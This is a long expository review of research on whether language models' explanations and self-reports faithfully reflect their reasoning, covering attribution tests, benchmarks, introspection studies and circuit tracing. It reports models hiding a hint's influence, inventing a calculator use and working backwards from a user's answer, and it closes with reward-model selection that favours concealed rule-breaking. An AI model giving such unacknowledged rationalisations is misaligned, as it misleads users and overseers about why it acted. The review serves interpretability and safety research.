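The results depended heavily on how the researchers set up each method. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than those it had recommended. A method's name or reputation therefore doesn't justify using it as a standard for comparison.

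A tester could apply the same design to the running example by fine-tuning an open language model on questions where the user's remark always names the correct answer. If changing the remark from B to C then changed the answer to C, the tester would know that the model followed the remark, and a sound attribution should give the remark a high score. Passing this test would still be limited evidence that the attribution method detects other influences, because natural influences may be weaker and more spread out across the prompt than a planted shortcut, which is usually strong and confined to a few words.

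Known answers are harder to create for open-ended writing. For biographies that models write from tables of facts, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* instead uses a program to match each sentence to the table entries with similar wording, and treats those entries as the likely sources. The match is only a rough guide, because a model may have learned a famous person's birthplace in training and write it without using the table.

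### Criteria that prefer different attributions

Without a planted answer, testers usually judge an attribution by changing the input and checking the output, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. A third criterion, infidelity, checks how well the scores predict the size of the change in output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. A lower value is better.

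Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these criteria can rank attributions in opposite orders. Their example has four input parts and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing part 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two parts present, the output is 1 for parts 1 and 2, 7 for parts 2 and 3, 6 for parts 3 and 4, and 5 for parts 1 and 4. The table compares three attributions.

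| Scores for parts 1 to 4 | Top two parts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

In the second row, keeping only parts 2 and 3 gives an output of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves parts 1 and 4, which give an output of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Infidelity is the average squared error over the four single removals, (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5.

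Each attribution does best on one criterion, and more precise measurement wouldn't change that. The first predicts the effect of removing any single part, the second picks the pair that on its own best supports the output, and the third picks the pair whose removal does the most damage. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight published criteria and find that they differ in which inputs they compare, what response they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. A list of important words doesn't specify any of this, so the evaluator has to decide how to interpret the list. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision should be based on how people will use the explanation.

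They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when refusing credit, which must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries and omit the largest effect.

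Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice meant to help people find errors should list the factors that have the largest effect when changed alone. But this rule has the same weakness as leave-one-out, because if either of two factors were enough to cause the whole penalty, the notice would name neither.

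The choice of baseline also depends on the purpose. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. An example in the procedure they examined uses a much stronger applicant, which could draw attention to differences that didn't matter for approval.

Similarly, in the running example, a user who wanted an independent opinion needs to know whether the model would have chosen B without the remark. The tester should therefore remove the remark rather than check whether it alone was enough to produce that choice.

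## How well do the tests separate faithful from unfaithful explanations?

Researchers can check an attribution method by planting a shortcut in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. Similarly, to check a test of verbal explanations, they need a set of explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava create such a set in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing the facts stored in a model.

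### Two models that agree for different reasons

To check whether a faithfulness test works, the researchers give two copies of a model different false facts: one that Berlin is the capital of France, the other that London is. Both copies should answer no to "Is Paris the capital of France?", but for different reasons. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" describes the first copy's reason, and the same sentence with London describes the second's. The researchers then apply the test to both explanations on one copy and see whether that copy's own explanation scores higher.

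They changed the models' knowledge in two ways. In-context editing, which they used for their main results, adds the new fact to the prompt. The other method, MEMIT, changes the model's weights. The table shows one example from each of their four tasks.

| Task | Question | What the model is told | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a lawyer. | She is a lawyer, not a singer. | She is a researcher, not a singer. |
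| Analogies | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | The capital of France is Lyon. | Both are cities in those countries. | Both are the capitals of those countries. |
| Counting | How many of these are fruit: apple, dog, grape? | An apple is a fruit and a dog is an animal. | Apple and grape are fruits. | Dog and grape are fruits. |
| Multi-hop questions | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 4 and Eastwood has 7. | Baldwin has 4 and Eastwood has 7. | Baldwin has 3 and Eastwood has 7. |

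For the main results, the researchers supplied the explanations themselves, because a model might not mention the edited fact in its own. They therefore couldn't check tests that need the model to write a new explanation after each edit, such as the insertion test. They also couldn't check tests that compute one correlation over a whole dataset, because their method needs a score for each explanation. As a result, several of the main black-box tests remain unchecked.

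### How to count a tie

The benchmark's measure is diagnosticity, which is how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Chan, Kong and Liang proposed it in 2022 for attributions, with random scores as the unfaithful examples. Random words would not make a sensible explanation, which is why Zaman and Srivastava edit the model instead. For a set $Z$ of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$, the diagnosticity of a test $F$ is

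$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} d(u,v), \qquad d(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u) > F(v) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u) = F(v) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u) < F(v) \end{cases}$$

A test that assigns random scores gets 0.5 on average.

The score given to a tie matters a great deal for yes-or-no tests, which tie whenever both explanations pass or both fail. Suppose a test ties on 96 of 100 pairs, picks the faithful explanation in three and picks the unfaithful one in one. If ties counted as failures, its diagnosticity would be 0.03, far worse than guessing, even though the test was usually right when it made a choice. With half a point for each tie, it gets 0.51. This score is fairer because the test rarely picks the wrong explanation, though it is also rarely useful because it usually ties.

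### The results

Zaman and Srivastava checked six tests, one of them in two versions, on two small and now old models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The first number in each cell below is for Qwen and the second is for Gemma.

| Test | Fact checking | Counting | Multi-hop | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc explanation | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
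| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Reasoning replaced by dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Mistake added to reasoning | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
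| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |

Only the filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. Each of the other tests failed to do so on multi-hop questions with at least one model. The filler test still picked the wrong explanation for about four in ten of Gemma's multi-hop questions, so it isn't reliable for judging a single explanation.

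Simulatability scored almost exactly 0.5 everywhere because of the benchmark's design. In this version of the test, a smaller model tries to predict the answer with and without the explanation. For a question about Rihanna, "She is a lawyer, not a singer" and "She is a researcher, not a singer" both lead it to predict "no", so the two explanations usually tie. Mayne and colleagues used a version that asks for predictions about a different question, which might separate them. For example, a reader of the first explanation would expect the model to say yes if asked whether Rihanna is a lawyer.

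### Yes-or-no and continuous scores

The four tests that alter the reasoning originally checked only whether the answer changes. The table uses continuous versions, which measure how far the probability of the answer falls. For rewording, a smaller fall is better. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two versions on Qwen.

| Test | Fact checking | Counting | Multi-hop | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
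| Dots, yes-or-no | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Dots, continuous | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.561 |
| Cut short, yes-or-no | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.501 |
| Cut short, continuous | 0.756 | 0.566 | 0.468 | 0.534 |

The yes-or-no version of the filler test did no better than guessing on any task, so the test's success depends entirely on the continuous score. This supports Siegel and colleagues' argument that tests should use probabilities when they are available. But the continuous version of the rewording test scored lower than the yes-or-no version on three of the four tasks.

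A continuous score also requires the tester to decide whether to count any change in the answer's probability or only falls. Suppose that replacing one explanation with dots lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and replacing another raises it from 0.70 to 0.95. The second explanation looks more faithful if any change counts, because 0.25 is larger than 0.10, but the first does if only falls count. Zaman and Srivastava counted only falls, and report that this choice had a significant effect on the results.

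The way a test damages the explanation also affects the results. The original filler test replaces every character of the explanation with three dots, which makes a very long and strange text. Replacing the whole explanation with just three dots raised the scores on every task except counting, where they stayed about the same. Stars, dashes and rarer symbols worked about as well as dots. The test that cuts the reasoning short originally kept the first third of the characters, so it often stopped mid-sentence. Cutting at more natural points brought the two models' results closer together on every task except analogies, so some of the earlier difference was evidently a reaction to broken text.

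The version with three dots also makes it easier to see what the filler test measures. Its score is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{explanation}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{three dots})$$

and the second term is the same for both explanations in a pair. The test therefore prefers whichever explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer. This is a sensible guide when the model has just read that Rihanna is a lawyer and one of the explanations contradicts that. It is a worse guide in the running example, where a detailed argument about maize could make a model more confident in B than "You said B" does. The filler test would then prefer the false explanation. Zaman and Srivastava also used this test to argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a cue, and its good results here are only limited support for that use.

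### Did the edits work?

The labels are right only if the edit made the model base its answer on the new fact. To check this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the explanations in each pair, which is lower for text the model finds more likely. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity. It did in nearly all the fact-checking pairs and in fewer of the multi-hop and counting pairs. It did in less than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the models had already learned the capitals in question too well.

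The analogy results are therefore unreliable, as the paper warns. A model told that the capital of France is Lyon may still treat Paris as the capital, in which case the explanation labelled unfaithful could be the faithful one. CC-SHAP's scores varied most on these analogy questions, from 0.318 to 0.939, but neither figure is good evidence of how well it works. On the other three tasks, its scores ranged from 0.438 to 0.658.

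Perplexity separated the fact-checking pairs better than any of the faithfulness tests did, but it would be a poor faithfulness test. If the prompt contains "Rihanna is a lawyer", that sentence will have low perplexity when repeated, whether or not the model used the fact to answer the question. For the same reason, low perplexity is only partial evidence that an edit worked as intended.

MEMIT changes the model's weights instead of putting the fact in the prompt. Its edits worked better than prompt edits on analogies and counting but much worse on fact checking, and it could not handle the multi-hop facts. The tests' scores differed significantly between the two editing methods only on fact checking. Scores were somewhat but not significantly lower when Qwen wrote its own explanations, and on analogies and counting those explanations often failed to reflect the edit.

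### What could an attribution test detect?

CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input influenced the answer and the explanation. In the example about Paris, the two explanations follow the same question and answer and differ only in one word, "Berlin" or "London". Neither word is in the question. Which explanation is faithful depends on a fact stored in the model or added to its prompt, and the researchers held the added fact fixed and left it out of the scoring. CC-SHAP could therefore detect the difference only through indirect changes in how much the question's words influenced the output.

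Suppose the relative influences of "Paris", "capital" and "France" are (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) on the answer, (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) on the Berlin explanation and (0.20, 0.38, 0.42) on the London explanation. The CC-SHAP scores are then 0.811 for Berlin and 0.816 for London. If the model was told about Berlin, this pair counts as a failure because London scores higher, and the size of the difference doesn't affect diagnosticity. Errors in the estimated Shapley values could easily be larger than this difference. We should therefore expect a result of roughly 0.5 on such questions, and that result is weak evidence about whether CC-SHAP would detect that a user's remark had influenced an answer.

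Counting is a fairer task for an attribution test because the two explanations name different words from the question. If a model classifies apples and grapes as fruit, removing "apple" changes the number of fruits, but removing "dog" doesn't. The answer and the explanation that names "apple" should therefore both depend more on "apple" than on "dog". Yet CC-SHAP scored between 0.466 and 0.551 on this task. Imperfect edits and noisy Shapley values may partly explain this result, but it is the most damaging one for CC-SHAP in the benchmark.

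Tests of the model's internals are better suited to detecting differences in stored knowledge. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, by Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, describes one that makes a model unlearn a reasoning step. If MEMIT had inserted the claim that Berlin is the capital of France into a model, erasing that claim should make the model's "no" less likely, while erasing a claim about London should have little effect. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test that finds the concepts active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. The test then removes those concepts from the direct run and measures how far the answer's probability falls. The knowledge-editing benchmark includes neither test.

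A benchmark for input attribution would need two models whose answers depend on different parts of the same prompt. For example, a researcher could train one model to follow the hint "I think the answer is B" and another to ignore it, then test both on questions where B is correct. Both models would answer B, but the explanation "You said B" would be faithful only for the first. Input attribution should show that the hint influenced only the first model's answer.

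### Benchmarks of whole chains of thought

Knowledge editing produces short explanations with one fact in dispute. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses chains of thought from four models, which people labeled as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses AUROC to measure how well various signals predict those labels. AUROC is the chance that a random unfaithful example gets a more suspicious score than a random faithful one, counting ties as half. It works like diagnosticity, except that the two examples may come from different questions. The results below are for 633 responses from two small open models.

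| Signal of unfaithfulness | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| Removing a step has little effect | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the text unfaithful | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels better than any faithfulness test except the language-model judge. In the full set of labels, 69% of the unfaithful examples had wrong answers. A test can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mostly detects mistakes, so Angdembay and colleagues also report results separately for correct and wrong answers.

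The step-removal test did worse than guessing. It removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability, assuming that the change will be larger when the reasoning is faithful. But when the answer was correct, removing a step changed the probability by an average of 0.230 for reasoning that people had labelled faithful, compared with 0.405 for reasoning they had labelled a justification after the fact. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again without one of the steps, while a justification built around the answer needs all of them. The filler test succeeded on edited facts by treating dependence on the text as a sign of faithfulness, but here the answer depended more on the text when the reasoning was unfaithful.

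However, these labels are people's judgements, and people who read an explanation tend to judge its plausibility. A language model that reads the same text may agree with them because it applies similar standards, so its score of 0.771 doesn't establish that it can detect unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues therefore also built a set of examples with hints. On one algebra problem, Llama 3.1 8B answered E without a hint. When given a hint towards B, the correct answer, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that didn't mention the hint or otherwise reveal its influence.

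The labels in this set come from an experiment instead of a reader's opinion, and the step-removal test again gave the wrong ranking. The labels are still imperfect because a sampled answer can change by chance, and researchers dispute whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that related tests scored below chance on examples with constructed answers.

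The way researchers produce unfaithful examples can affect what a detector learns. Angdembay and colleagues told models to choose an answer first and then write reasoning for it, and trained simple classifiers to detect such reasoning from the models' activations. These classifiers failed on responses that people had labelled. Classifiers trained on answers changed by a hint did work on those responses, but only for some models and datasets. A detector that works on rationalisations that models were told to write may therefore miss the ones they produce unprompted.

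Disagreement among tests has practical effects even when nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness tests to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The tests often disagreed about which explanations were the most faithful. Choosing the top-ranked explanations improved accuracy slightly on average but sometimes reduced it, depending on the test, the task and the model. Higher accuracy wouldn't show which test was right, because an unfaithful explanation can still help a model solve a problem.

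None of the signals in Angdembay and colleagues' audit measures the prompt's influence, but Jia and colleagues' comparison of two models included a gradient-based measure. The two models' scores differed significantly on every measure they tried, even the one that ranked the models in the wrong order. A clear difference in scores is therefore weak evidence that a test measures faithfulness, unless the tester knows which explanation should have scored higher.

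## Does a self-report come from the process it describes?

A model can describe itself accurately without checking its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model calling itself "a transformer-based language model". The description is true, but the model may give it only because it was trained to. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would change if the internal state it describes changed.

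In the running example, a model might say "You said B, so I went with B" because it learned in training that language models tend to defer to users. If it did defer, the report is accurate but not grounded. On another question, it might answer B from its own knowledge and give the same report, which would then be false. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that grounding matters for safety because a model's general knowledge about itself can't cover every new situation, while a report that depends on its actual state is more likely to stay accurate.

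### Preferences learned from choices

To test whether a model's self-reports are accurate, researchers need a fact about the model that it can't guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created such facts by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. A character always preferred the option with the higher score

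$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, rescaled to a common range, and $w_i$ is its weight. If Macbeth's weight on ceiling height was −80, he preferred low ceilings, which common sense wouldn't predict. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

After training, the researchers inferred the weights each model was using from its new choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without letting it state a choice. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' reports correlated with those inferred weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guessing explains little of the result.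 The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about preferences that the fine-tuning hadn't instilled improved too, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

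### Retrieving a fact or observing a process

These results establish that the reports were partly accurate, but not that they were grounded. The fine-tuning on choices could have produced accurate reports in two ways:

```
grounded:      training ──► preference ──► choices and report

not grounded:  training ──► preference ──► choices
               training ──► separate fact ──► report
```

In the second case, the model has learned to prefer low ceilings and, separately, to say that Macbeth prefers them. Erasing the preference would not change the report. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't rule it out.

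In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a critical review with new experiments, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt. But they note that the models may have retrieved stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring what they were doing. For introspection in a strong sense, they require that the report depend on internal information that the prompt doesn't supply, and that the model represent its own states as states, not just use them. For example, a model that classifies a film review uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody takes this as evidence that the model observes that representation.

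Cue tests have a similar weakness. The user's remark is in the prompt, so a model can mention it by rereading the prompt, even if it has no information about how the remark affected its answer.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the internal state directly. Lindsey added patterns that represent a concept, such as text in capitals, to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Morris and Plunkett considered the detection good evidence that the reports were grounded in the internal state, because a pattern for capitals is unrelated to the idea of an injection. However, Singh and colleagues found that four open models often reported an injection when only an unusual prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Such reports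 may come from detecting something unusual in general, rather than an injection specifically.

Results on open models conflict. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal states of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5007. Yet a simple classifier detected the change from the activations of two of the models, with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%, so those two models contained information about the change that their answers didn't reflect.

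In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt. Three open models identified the right position 44 to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These results are better than Ferrara's, which may be partly because the researchers selected the concepts that the models located best.

Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to particular attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. They replaced some heads' outputs with their outputs from a run without an injection. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two later heads affected which position it named.

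### Building matched models

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the preference task to test whether choices and reports share an internal cause. They trained open Qwen3 models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The training data contained only choices, and the 32-billion-parameter model made good choices long before it gave good reports.

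| Training checkpoint | Correlation of choices with intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues removed more and more of the adapter's layers to find where the preferences were stored. Choices and reports changed when the removal reached a certain layer, which was five or six layers earlier in the network for the later checkpoint than for the early one. They suspect that a model must store a preference early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to put it into words.

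A second experiment supports this. The self-reports of a 14-billion-parameter model were poor when all 40 of its layers had trainable adapters, but markedly better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 did. They were never good when only late layers had them.

For the main test, the researchers kept the two checkpoints in the table fixed and trained a second, much smaller adapter on top of each for one new character. The two small adapters in a pair had the same training data, settings and starting values. The researchers kept a pair only if both models chose well and usually gave reports in the right format. The correlation between reports and choices also had to be below 0.3 for the model built on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for the one built on the late checkpoint. This left 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed greatly in the accuracy of their reports.

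### Comparing deciding with reporting

The researchers then measured which parts of each small adapter mattered for deciding and which mattered for reporting. They increased the adapter's strength $\beta$ from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and measured how far the model's predictions still were from those with the adapter fully on:

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1 \,\|\, f_\beta)$$

Here $f_\beta$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at strength $\beta$. For a decision, they measured this at the letter of the chosen option. For a report, they averaged it over the positions that determine the reported weights, mainly their digits.

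This distance falls to zero as the adapter's strength increases. The researchers used integrated gradients, with the switched-off adapter as the baseline, to divide the fall among the numbers that the adapter added at each layer. This gave one list of scores for deciding and another for reporting, which they compared by cosine similarity.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate group, layer 38 mattered most for both reporting and deciding. In the inaccurate group, layer 38 mattered most for reporting, but layer 49 mattered most for deciding. This fits the idea that the inaccurate models stored their preferences in layers too late for their reports to use them.

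Ten pairs chosen at random, without the selection rules, showed a similar difference of 0.21. But the result depended on how many steps the researchers used to go from off to on. The difference was only 0.06 to 0.10 with one to three steps, and 0.26 to 0.31 with four to seven.

Their method is a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation, so it can be wrong when the output doesn't keep changing at its initial rate, as gradient times input can. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the change.

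Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also found in *AtP* that these errors can hide important components. Most of the error can also come from a few components. In a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four accounted for 80% of it.

Atkinson and colleagues therefore checked their scores by switching parts of the adapter on and off. They ranked its weight matrices by their influence on one task, switched on only the top $k$, and ran the other task. The share of the adapter's effect that this recovered was

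$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_{\text{full}} \,\|\, f_k)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_{\text{full}} \,\|\, f_0)}$$

where $f_{\text{full}}$, $f_k$ and $f_0$ are the predictions with all, $k$ or none of the matrices switched on. The models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share. Because this check changes the model and observes the result, it is stronger evidence of a shared cause than the gradient scores alone.

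### Why look inside the model?

These scores attribute influence to parts of the model rather than parts of the prompt. In this experiment, the prompts for deciding and reporting describe the same character and the same kinds of options, and neither includes the weights. Input attribution could show that a hotel's noise level influenced both the choice and the report, but not whether one stored preference produced both or the model had learned two separate facts.

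CC-SHAP can't show whether the user's remark influenced the answer and the explanation for the same reason. Attribution to internal parts of the model could show that the remark affected each through different parts. This kind of attribution also doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could work on a report in an unknown language.

But two tasks can use the same parts of a model without having much else in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used attribution to find the attention heads and other large components that mattered for each of six tasks. Disabling one task's components usually harmed a second task about as much as disabling the second task's own components. The components identified also depended on the attribution method. The sets that two methods found for the same task overlapped less than the sets that one of those methods found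 for different tasks.

Atkinson and colleagues' design reduces this problem. General skills, such as reading the options and writing a number, should mostly be in the fixed base model, while the scores cover only the small adapter that learned one character's preferences. The matched models also provide a comparison, because shared general skills should raise the similarity in both groups.

### How far does the result go?

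The similarity score separates groups of models better than it classifies individual ones. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate models and 0.10 among the inaccurate ones, so the two groups overlapped. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate model would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time.

Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as evidence that a report is faithful, but don't treat a low score as strong evidence that it isn't. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator" that gives the right weights without drawing on the process behind its choices, but no independent measure of grounding exists to confirm this.

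The length of the foundation's training could also explain the result, because every accurate model used the late foundation and every inaccurate one used the early foundation. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters that all used the early foundation. Characters with more accurate reports had more similar scores for deciding and reporting, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

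The task is also narrow, since each preference consists of five weights in a linear formula. The researchers applied the method to small adapters, not whole models. They repeated the layer-removal experiment on Gemma 4 and again found the preferences in early layers of a model that reported them accurately, but they ran the similarity comparison only on Qwen3. Nobody knows whether it would work for the reasons behind a medical diagnosis or for a model's decision to follow a user's remark.

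Even a clear result would answer only part of Singh and colleagues' objection. If one stored preference drives both the model's choices and its reports, changing that preference should change both, and the reports are grounded in it. But the model may retrieve the preference each time without observing itself make a choice. Such a result could be enough for someone who wants to know what the model prefers, but it wouldn't establish that the model monitors its own states.

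### Attribution to learned features

Scores for adapter weights show which parts of the model influenced the output, but not what those parts represent. A sparse autoencoder can help. This separate network rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and many of these features match concepts that people recognise. A tester could then check whether a feature for deferring to the user influenced the answer.

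*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests whether attribution methods can identify which features inside a language model matter, using 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the features whether a film review was positive, then computed Shapley values and other attributions for the classifiers. For comparison, they strengthened each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured whether this made "wonderful" more likely relative to "awful".

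The Shapley values had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of these effects. Their correlations with the effects' direction were −0.05 and −0.16, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. The Shapley values therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but no indication of the direction in which those features pushed the output.

Part of the mismatch may come from the design, because the attributions explained the classifiers while the interventions tested GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a feature that has little effect on GPT-2's next word.

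The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. Shapley values identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792 when a positive or negative clause was added, but only 0.520, close to chance, when the word that carried the sentiment was deleted. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The deleted text may therefore have mattered even if an attribution finds no important feature. These results cover one small, old model and one simple task, so they are mainly a reason to check feature attributions by intervention.

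### Tracing stated reasoning

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) followed chains of features through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates part of the original with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the output. They then suppressed groups of features in the original model to check whether its behaviour changed as the graph predicted.

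The graph showed that when the model correctly added 36 and 59, its features estimated the sum as roughly 92 and separately computed that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When then asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught at school, saying that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes, since its explanations imitate those in its training text.

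They also compared three chains of thought:

- **A faithful calculation.** The model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied.
- **An invented calculation.** The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one.
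- **Reasoning backwards.** The model again needed this cosine, which it would then multiply by 5, but the user said they had worked out the final answer as 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine.

In the last case, as in the running example, a user's suggestion shaped the reasoning that supposedly supports it. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion led to some second-guessing but didn't change the answer.

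The graphs connect specific steps in the reasoning to what the model computed, which a single similarity score can't do. But they gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The team also had a clear idea of what to look for in these examples, which an auditor often wouldn't have. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one part of the prompt over another, so it could show that the model worked backwards from the user's answer, but not why it used that answer.

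## What happens when models are trained to pass these tests?

Developers can use a faithfulness test to train a model as well as to check it. One reason to train on the test is that ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. Developers often train a model to write responses that score highly with a reward model, a second model that grades text. The reward model's only input is the text, so it can't distinguish a true explanation from a convincing false one.

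Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. The model got 18.1 percentage points more answers right than when the book contained an unrelated solution, but it acknowledged using the book only 1.6 points more often. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, which raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the acknowledgement rate from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model marked down responses that acknowledged using the solution, because they openly broke the instruction, and gave high scores to responses that used it without saying so.

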